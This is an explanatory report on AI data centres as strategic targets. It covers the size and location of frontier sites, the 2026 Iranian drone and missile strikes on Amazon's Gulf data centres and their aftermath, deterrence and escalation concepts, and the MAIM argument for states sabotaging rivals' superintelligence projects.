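# Data centres and chip supply chains as strategic targets: escalation, deterrence and physical security

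## What is frontier compute, and why does it stand in so few places?

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses the specialised chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence systems. Frontier compute means the chips and data centres used for the most capable of those systems. A handful of companies, most of them American, own the largest sites, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Military analysts have begun to treat the sites as possible targets. Iranian strikes hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026. Writing about those strikes for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College expect other states to find such sites attractive targets too, because they are large, immobile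 and expensive, and many organisations depend on each one.

### Inside an AI data centre

The site's main computing hardware is the accelerator, a chip that performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

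Operators mount the accelerators in racks, which are tall metal cabinets, and connect the racks with a fast internal network. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a late-2025 explainer by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, gives these figures. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators in reserve.

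This supporting equipment also needs power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its accelerators alone. Analysts usually give the size of a site in megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the capacity of the computing equipment without the cooling, and the figures below do the same.

The same hardware can train models and serve them to users. In training, tens of thousands of chips or more work on one calculation for weeks or months. They constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Serving, or inference, means answering users' requests with a finished model. A small group of chips can handle each request independently, and distance adds little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and four times as long to Tokyo, while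 a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Companies could therefore spread serving widely without users noticing. Training benefits from a single very large site, although one site can do both jobs at once.

Frontier compute is only part of the world's AI compute, most of which probably goes to users other than the leading developers, as Epoch AI has argued. The leading developers do not own most of the compute they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. So an attack on one company's data centre could interrupt another company's model.

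### Why companies build so large and in so few places

Racks stand close together because the chips need fast connections, which also partly explains the size of whole campuses (sites where several data centre buildings share power and networking). Engineers can split a training run between distant sites, but the links between them add points of failure. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected the largest training run two years later to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and the largest planned site to have twice that capacity. Its best guess was that training at one site would remain the norm over those two years, but it called this far from clear because a company that spreads its training can use spare electricity in several places.

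Electricity is a harder constraint. The same explainer projected that AI data centres in the United States would need 20 to 30 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average electricity generation in the United States, 2.5 percent in China, 25 percent in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in Britain. Smaller countries can host a few very large sites but would struggle to support a buildout on the American scale. Within the United States, developers favour states such as Texas, where natural gas is plentiful and approvals come faster.

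Speed of approval matters more than the price of electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the returns on a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. For an American site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million. Chips make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so savings on land or labour make little difference, whereas each month of delay postpones nearly $200 million in revenue.

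Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They warn that their model rests on contestable assumptions and that its trends are more reliable than any single figure. Their baseline also leaves out the war in the Gulf, which matters for the UAE because it ranks first mainly by building quickly. Still, the estimates explain why companies concentrate in a few regions even when others offer cheap power and a cool climate.

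Epoch AI suggests that a company might also save by building one five-gigawatt site instead of five one-gigawatt sites, because it would have to win regulatory approval once rather than five times. This probably matters less than the supply of power. A bigger site also makes it easier to train a more capable model, which gives developers a reason to want the largest one available.

### How large the sites are, and what they cost

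In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed it second to a campus of about 1,037 MW in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The order changes if sites are ranked by computing capacity instead of power, because some chips do more work per watt.

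| Site | Owner | IT power, late 2026 | Computing capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These numbers are outside estimates by Epoch AI. About four in five of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the gap between first and second place means little. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That growth is too large for such errors to explain. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

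Epoch AI tracks 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, and the five largest account for about 26 percent of that. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the tracked sites contain around 46 percent of all AI compute, with a wide margin of error (30 to 79 percent). If power is a rough proxy for computing capacity, the top five sites hold about 12 percent of the world total, or perhaps anywhere from 8 to 20 percent. That is a large share for five sites, but losing any one of them would still leave most of the world's AI compute untouched. A developer that had concentrated its training on one campus would be far more exposed than the global figure suggests.

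Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, more than twice the $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, New Carlisle has cost about $39 billion so far. The same estimate comes to about $30 billion per gigawatt of a site's total power, which includes cooling. The Wall Street Journal reported a higher figure in September 2026, at least $50 billion per gigawatt, though some of the difference may come from what each estimate counts.

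### Which countries hold the compute

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports these shares as of October 2026, based on customs records. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States 75 percent and China 15 percent. It covered only the large clusters in its own dataset, so the lower Chinese figure in 2026 may not reflect a real decline.

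The figures for China are the least reliable in this field. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because public information is so scarce. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's total. Even with a generous allowance for hidden chips, China is far behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

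Little frontier compute is outside the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all the major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to contain less computing power than New Carlisle alone. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though some of it is abroad. Most potential targets are therefore in the United States, and many of the others belong to American companies.

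### Why the sites are hard to hide

A campus that draws as much power as a city can be detected long before it opens. Thousands of people from many different firms work on its construction (about 3,000 at Abilene in July 2025). American companies need air-quality permits for their backup generators, and local governments often publish the applications, sometimes including the number of buildings planned. Commercial satellite images show the land being cleared and the roofs going on. Once the site is running, its cooling equipment is visible from above, because machinery that releases so much heat has to stand in the open. Epoch AI concludes that the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, is a poor one.

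Epoch AI does this work with purchased images and public documents. The firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to business clients, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A state with its own reconnaissance satellites can presumably do better. A later section discusses whether such monitoring could support an agreement between rivals.

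Satellite images and permits leave gaps, however. Sites under 100 MW are difficult to find and may together hold a lot of compute. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less workable as chips run hotter. Many countries publish no permits. An observer also can't tell for certain from an image of a roof who rents the machines inside, or whether they are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A rival state can therefore know the location and rough size of the large campuses and still be unsure which matters most to the AI project that worries it.

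### Four terms from the study of deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to achieve its aim. For example, air defences around a power station deter an enemy if they convince it that its missiles would not get through. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker in return, without making the target any harder to attack. During the Cold War, neither superpower could have stopped a large nuclear attack, and each relied on the threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

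An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from the mildest to the most severe. Between two states, it might run from a diplomatic protest through sanctions, a naval blockade and air strikes to nuclear war. The ranking helps each side judge whether a response matches the provocation or goes beyond it. Much of the danger comes from acts that the two sides would rank differently.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first. Two air forces that keep all their bombers on open runways lack it, because whichever attacks first can destroy the other's planes on the ground, and both commanders know this. If both sides move their bombers into shelters that would survive a first attack, neither has this reason to strike first.

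Deterrence by denial looks difficult for a large, fixed and visible data centre, at least until its owner protects it or can do without it. The threat of punishment may deter attackers more. Vogt and Kollars, in the Modern War Institute article, observe that most American and Chinese data centres lie inside national borders, which shields them from all but the most aggressive attacks. This is partly because of distance, but a missile strike on Indiana would also be an attack on the American homeland, very high on any escalation ladder, and the attacker would have to expect retaliation. Covert sabotage or a cyberattack on the same campus would sit several rungs lower. So might a strike on an American company's data centre in a third country, where the host government and Washington would each have to decide who should respond. Vogt and Kollars expect Russia to favour "gray-zone" attacks in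 northern Europe, which are hostile acts that stay below the threshold of open war.

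## What happened to the data centres attacked in the 2026 Iran war?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran answered with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. Within about two days its drones had damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing power and storage to other organisations. More attacks followed, and others were claimed that may never have happened. Most of the claims came from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The table separates losses that the owner or the country concerned acknowledged from those reported only by other sources.

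| Date (2026) | Site | Acknowledged by the owner or the country hit | Claimed or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | AWS, UAE | Drones struck two data centres directly | |
| 1–2 March | AWS, Bahrain | A nearby drone strike damaged one data centre | IRGC: it chose the site because of US military work there |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | A strike hit a building linked to the bank | Press reports: the building was a data centre |
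| 1 April | AWS, Bahrain | Fire at an unnamed company's site after an Iranian attack; AWS lost a second zone in April | Unnamed source: the site was Amazon's |
| 2 April | Oracle, Dubai | Nothing | IRGC: it struck the site. Dubai: no attack took place |
| 21 July | AWS, Bahrain | Nothing | IRGC: cruise missiles destroyed the site |
| 22 July | Unnamed data centre, UAE | Nothing | Iran's armed forces: they destroyed it |

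### The first strikes and the outage

AWS was slow to say what had caused the damage. On 1 March it told customers that "objects" had struck a data centre in the UAE and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off the power. Amazon did not confirm that Iran was responsible, according to 404 Media's *amazon data centers on fire after iranian missile strikes on dubai*. The problems in Bahrain appear to have begun on the morning of 2 March, judging by the AWS notices collected in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS first described a "localized power issue" that would take many hours to fix, then said the repair would take at least a day. It did not blame drones until the early hours of 3 March, Gulf time, when it also reported structural damage, lost power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires, and said it expected a "prolonged" recovery.

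AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which have separate power and networks so that if one fails, the others can keep running. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the damaged ones. Three large banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank) reported disruptions, as did the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists these outages. It also cites the Uptime Institute, a data centre research and certification body, which considered the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the very largest).

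The effects stayed mostly in the Gulf. The Associated Press observed in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, published by WTOP, that the physical damage caused only local and limited disruption, whereas some earlier AWS failures had spread around the world because the fault was in software. For the customers affected, though, the disruption was out of proportion to the damage. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, by Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, rates the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive.

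The attackers needed few hits to achieve this. By 2 March the UAE's defence ministry had counted 689 incoming drones and said its forces had intercepted 645, or about 94 percent. Drones still reached two data centres and an airport.

### Bank Sepah and the lists of targets

On 11 March a strike hit a building in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, a large state bank with historical ties to the military. Iran blamed the United States and Israel. The semi-official Mehr agency called the building administrative, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026). But Harding and The Yeshiva World's *Airstrike Hits Iranian Military Bank Data Center* both describe it as a data centre that held salary data for the IRGC and the regular army. The Yeshiva World article relies on the Jerusalem Post and on Iran International, a London-based outlet.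 If these accounts are right, Iran was not the only party to the war that attacked data centres.

The strike's own effect is hard to determine. Harding writes that it disrupted military pay, but some of the disruption that followed would probably have happened anyway. An apparent cyberattack had hit Bank Sepah and another state bank the day before, and their online services were still largely down on the day of the strike.

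Iran's military command responded by threatening banks and economic centres linked to the United States or Israel. On the same day, a news outlet affiliated with the IRGC listed 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, all of them facilities of Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia or Oracle.

A second list, of 18 companies, followed on 31 March. It included Apple, Meta, Intel and Nvidia, as well as Tesla, Boeing and the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Claims Oracle Strike in UAE as Dubai Attack Fears Escalate*. It also included at least one non-American company, the UAE's leading AI company, G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The IRGC accused the companies of belonging to technology and AI networks that supported attacks on Iran, and warned their employees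 and people living nearby to protect themselves.

### April: a second loss in Bahrain and a disputed strike in Dubai

Amazon's position in Bahrain had worsened before the second list appeared. In late March the company acknowledged in *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* that the war had interrupted its services there, and it asked customers to keep moving their work elsewhere. On 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. According to Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, a source told the Financial Times that Amazon's cloud operations had been damaged. The source was probably right, because AWS later confirmed that it had lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline.

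The evidence is much weaker for the IRGC's claim that it struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai. On 2 April the Dubai Media Office called the claim fake news. According to ABP Live's *Did Iran Target Oracle’s Dubai Data Center?* (2026), the office denied even that Iran had attempted an attack. Oracle had not confirmed any damage when IBTimes UK reported the claim. Dubai's denial is not conclusive, because the city depends on foreign business and has an interest in appearing safe. But outages and company notices confirmed Amazon's losses, and the IRGC offered no comparable evidence for Oracle.

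In early April Iran also made the war's clearest threat against frontier compute, saying it would "annihilate" Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it at a cost of about $30 billion, with partners including Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, about the same as that of the largest American campuses operating in late 2026.

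### The July claims

A ceasefire began on 8 April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a Pakistani-brokered memorandum meant to lead to a lasting peace. On 8 July American forces struck Iran after an attack on a commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump suspended the ceasefire, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*.

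On 21 July the IRGC announced that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. It called the attack retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States made no immediate comment, and Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody could independently verify the claim. AWS listed the region as unavailable, but it had been unavailable for months, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The outage could therefore neither confirm nor rule out a strike, and a real strike would have made little further difference to customers.

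A day later, Brigadier General Abolfazl Shekarchi, a spokesman for Iran's armed forces, claimed that a large data centre in the UAE had been destroyed. *Генштаб ВС Ирана заявил об уничтожении крупного дата-центра в ОАЭ* (Рудич, 2026), a short Russian-language news item, reports the claim. It deserves no more weight than the IRGC's claim about Oracle until an owner or an independent observer supports it.

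### Damage, lost data and repair

Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew from hours to days and then to months. On 30 April AWS told customers that the UAE region would need several more months to recover. It had stopped billing there, and its status page listed 37 services as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. Conditions in Bahrain were worse. The database company MongoDB, which runs its service partly on AWS, warned customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they could not use or move their systems in Bahrain, and that it could not recover data stored only there.

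On 15 September AWS acknowledged that some losses were permanent. It could not restore data and systems that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to the updates quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

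Most customers escaped this loss because they had left AWS's Bahrain data centres before the second zone failed in April, following advice AWS began giving after the first damage in March, according to Reuters (*Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, The Times of Israel). Customers with copies elsewhere could resume work long before anyone repaired a building, but the rest lost their data permanently.

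AWS wrote that it could not restore access to what the attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain held, but some headlines went further. The French agency AFP, in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), wrote that the sites themselves could not be reactivated. AWS said it was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would report on progress there "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. In late October, almost eight months after the first strikes, Bahrain and parts of the UAE region were still out of service, and AWS had given no date for their return.

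Commercial data centres are easy to damage in a war. Their guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, as the Associated Press noted, and do nothing against a drone. The evidence on repair is harder to interpret, because the eight months reflect more than engineering work. The fighting resumed in July, AWS had to consider the safety of its staff, and a company may reasonably hesitate to install expensive new equipment within range of the same attacker. Other industries also faced long delays. Emirates Global Aluminium estimated that it might need a year to restore production at its Abu Dhabi plant, which Iran damaged in late March. The AWS case therefore gives a realistic idea of how long a site can stay closed during an unfinished war, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly an owner could rebuild in peacetime.

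### Investment in the Gulf after the strikes

Analysts told EnterpriseAM that construction of large AI projects in the Gulf, worth more than $100 billion, had continued without a broad stoppage as of late October, although insurance costs had risen sharply. Some projects ran late because the Strait of Hormuz was closed, and others because data centre builders everywhere were competing for the same equipment. Khazna, G42's data centre division, expected to deliver the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE in the last quarter of 2026. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030, but only $2 billion of this was new.

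American policy also favoured more building. In July, the month the ceasefire collapsed, Washington allowed G42 and its cloud company Core42 to buy advanced American chips without an export licence. It also gave eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, licence-free status for their projects in the UAE. The permission for the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies by then or Washington decides otherwise. The rule does not define what becoming American would involve. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) treats this deadline and the war as separate tests of the Gulf's plans. A slowdown in construction in 2027 could therefore have causes unrelated to Iranian drone attacks.

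The clearest change of plan concerns the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was considering a network of sites across the country instead, some of them underground or blast-resistant. The new plan was not final, and it would leave the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, where it is.

Commitments made before the war are a poor guide to what investors will do next. Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on building costs, thinks many companies are waiting to see what happens. Even before the war, he opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf, but the companies' behaviour is consistent with his doubts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia declined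 to comment to EnterpriseAM or did not reply. Meanwhile, two Egyptian firms have committed an initial $400 million to data centres in Egypt, partly in the hope of taking business from the Gulf.

Investors had little reason to feel reassured about the war. In late October the United States, Israel and Iran were still exchanging occasional strikes, though less intense than those of March and April, and there was no peace agreement or lasting ceasefire. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement aligned with Iran, had stepped up their attacks on Saudi Arabia, which postponed its annual investment conference. Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and warned governments and funds in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies.

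### Did the sites do American military work?

The IRGC explained the March attack in Bahrain by saying that AWS ran US military workloads there. AWS declined to comment, so the evidence for this claim is indirect. Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* says that American forces have reportedly used AI tools, especially Anthropic's Claude, for analysis and operational support, and that such models usually run on secure AWS servers. This makes it plausible that AWS supports the American military, but it doesn't show that any of that work was done in Bahrain.

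The most specific evidence suggests that the AWS site in Bahrain probably had no role in American operations against Iran, though it may have held some data with a military connection. Sean Gorman, a technology executive and US Air Force contractor, told the defence publication DefenseScoop that AWS keeps sensitive government workloads in facilities within the United States, Tom's Hardware reported. He accepted that the strikes might have affected contractors' data, or data that the military did not need for operations. Gorman does not speak for AWS or the Pentagon, and nobody has published a list of what the Bahrain site held.

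The IRGC's explanation, even if sincere, would account for only part of what Iran did. It concerned Bahrain, but the two direct hits in March were in the UAE. The list of 18 companies included a car maker and a bank. In July the IRGC said its claimed attack was revenge for a nuclear plant, and Ghalibaf's warning in October was openly meant to frighten investors. Retaliation and economic pressure fit these actions better than a search for military computers.

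The military argument is still useful to Iran because it could make a commercial building a lawful target, a question discussed in a later section. The semi-official news agency Mehr has already extended the argument to AI sites. Its article *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* ("The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure") asserts that a data centre loses its civilian protection once it serves both the economy and the military. It presents American technology projects in the Gulf, including Stargate UAE, as potential targets if the fighting resumes.

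Nobody in this war is known to have attacked a data centre to stop a frontier AI project. The Gulf sites that Iran hit belonged to a general cloud service, and the functions that AWS reported as impaired were mainly storage, databases and ordinary computing for banks, shops and other businesses. Iran was also already under heavy bombardment when it struck them, so it did not have to consider whether the attack would start a war. A state at peace that was worried about a rival's progress in AI would have to weigh that risk, and it would need a different reason to strike.

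## Why might a state attack a rival's AI infrastructure?

A state might attack a rival's AI infrastructure to weaken the rival's forces in a war, to inflict economic pain, or to stop the rival from gaining AI capabilities that would give it a decisive advantage. One strike could serve all three purposes, but the best targets and timing differ for each. Only the third purpose gives a state at peace a reason to start a conflict over AI itself.

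### Weakening an enemy's forces or economy

Data centres become more valuable targets in a war as armed forces come to depend on them. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general and now dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, argued in a Washington Post op-ed that the Pentagon will need data infrastructure to connect its missiles, aircraft, space systems and drones, and called data "a strategic asset" (Fortune, 2026). Outside the military, American federal agencies and infrastructure operators have begun to use AI for daily decisions, cybersecurity and emergency management, which makes the data centres behind those tools more valuable as physical targets, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

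Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* summarises a model of this kind of contest, built by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. In the model, two countries each try to increase their own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Each can also try to degrade the other's supply, by force or by indirect means such as cyber operations and economic coercion. The researchers have not yet run numerical simulations, so the model shows how an attack could reduce a country's power in AI but does not estimate how large the loss would be.

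A state already at war would gain more by interrupting the AI systems that enemy forces are using now than by stopping a training run, since a model due next year would not affect the current fighting. Those systems may run in ordinary commercial or government data centres, so the attacker would not necessarily choose the largest campus. Like Iran in 2026, it would also have less reason to worry about retaliation.

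A state might attack data centres to put economic pressure on a rival. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US GDP, and that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. The New Carlisle campus, at about $39 billion, equals around 6 percent of the American figure. Destroying it would be a disaster for Amazon and Anthropic but would do limited direct damage to the American economy. The attacker would have to rely mainly on fear of further attacks, which raises insurance costs and makes investors hesitate, as Iran hoped in the Gulf. That requires a public attack, whereas a state that only wanted to slow down a rival's AI project might prefer that nobody found out what had gone wrong.

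### The MAIM argument

The best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that rival states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. It presents MAIM both as a description of the situation the major powers are already in and as something governments should try to keep stable.

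The bids that worry them are attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, condenses their case into three claims and two conclusions. Spelled out more fully, it runs as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could gain overwhelming power over its rivals, perhaps including the means to neutralise their nuclear weapons.
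2. A state that built a superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger every other country as well as itself.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and they will act before it is finished.
4. They will be able to act, because a large AI project is visible and relatively easy to sabotage.
5. A state that understands all this will expect its own bid for dominance to fail, and will hold back.

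The most disputed part of the argument is whether the threat would deter a rival, and a later section examines the objections. The motive to attack does not depend on deterrence working, because a state that accepted the rest of the argument would have more reason to carry out its threat if the rival pressed on.

The claim about overwhelming power has had influential supporters in Washington. Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research organisation, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might bring "a significant first-mover advantage" through the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe AI that matches or outperforms humans across a wide range of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington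 an AI race* traces how American policy circles took up the idea after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. The idea's popularity matters for predicting attacks, even though it is no evidence that the idea is true, because leaders will act on what they believe about a rival's project.

Even a rival with good intentions could lose control of its AI. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, think human extinction is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Their view is much stronger than any most governments have expressed. A government that came to share it would want to stop every superintelligence project, whichever country was responsible.

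Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also consider a world much like the one MAIM describes, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They think AI projects are probably highly visible and vulnerable to sabotage at present, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Security would also need to be strong enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to follow each other's progress and interfere. They expect AI development to be slower in such a world but rate the risk of war as high.

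Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to begin with mild measures and move up an escalation ladder only if those fail. The first step is espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how close it is. The second is covert sabotage, which slows the project while leaving the owner unsure whether anyone attacked it. The third is open sabotage, such as a cyberattack with obvious effects, which the owner can tell was an attack. The fourth is a kinetic attack on the data centres, and the last is wider war, or threats against targets unrelated to AI. The three call kinetic attacks likely unnecessary, a point missing from summaries that reduce MAIM to a plan for bombing data centres. Presumably they think milder sabotage would be enough.

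### Why a state might prefer to fight early

MAIM applies an older idea from the study of war, the preventive attack. A state attacks preventively when it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight while it still has a good chance, even though the danger may be years away. A preemptive attack, by contrast, responds to an enemy attack that seems about to begin.

Suppose one country is two years from superintelligence and its rival is four years away. Both would suffer badly in a war, so they should be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The leader could promise never to use its advantage against the rival, and the rival could promise not to attack. But the leader would have to keep its promise later, when the rival could no longer punish a breach. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even if the leader's current government is sincere, the rival would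 also have to trust every government that followed. The rival could instead ask the leader to stop work, but it would need a way to verify that the work had stopped. War can therefore break out even if neither side wants it and each understands the other.

States do not always attack when a rival is developing a dangerous technology. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear weapons facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. China built the bomb, and no nuclear war followed. An attack would have had serious and certain drawbacks, while the danger from a Chinese bomb was distant, and the United States proved able to live with it.

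AI would make the timing harder to judge because a new model, unlike a nuclear test, can appear without any visible event. In *Superpowers and AGI*, discussed below, Jacob Stokes divides the race between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single, observable moment. The preventive motive should be strongest when a rival is on the cusp, but outsiders may be unable to tell when that is. A government that waits for proof could act too late, but attacking without proof could start a war over a project that was going to fail. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the speed of the race itself.

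### What the CNAS report recommended

The possibility of strikes on Chinese data centres made the news in September 2026, after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Stokes's report on 27 August. Stokes is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, but does not predict whether or when it will come.

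The summary ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers, none of which is to carry out a strike. The closest is to hold an exercise to work out when and how Washington might try to keep China from building AGI. Others are to create diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, to track the inputs and performance of frontier systems, and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes had probably not settled on bombing, since that last proposal allows for the United States failing to stop China or choosing not to try.

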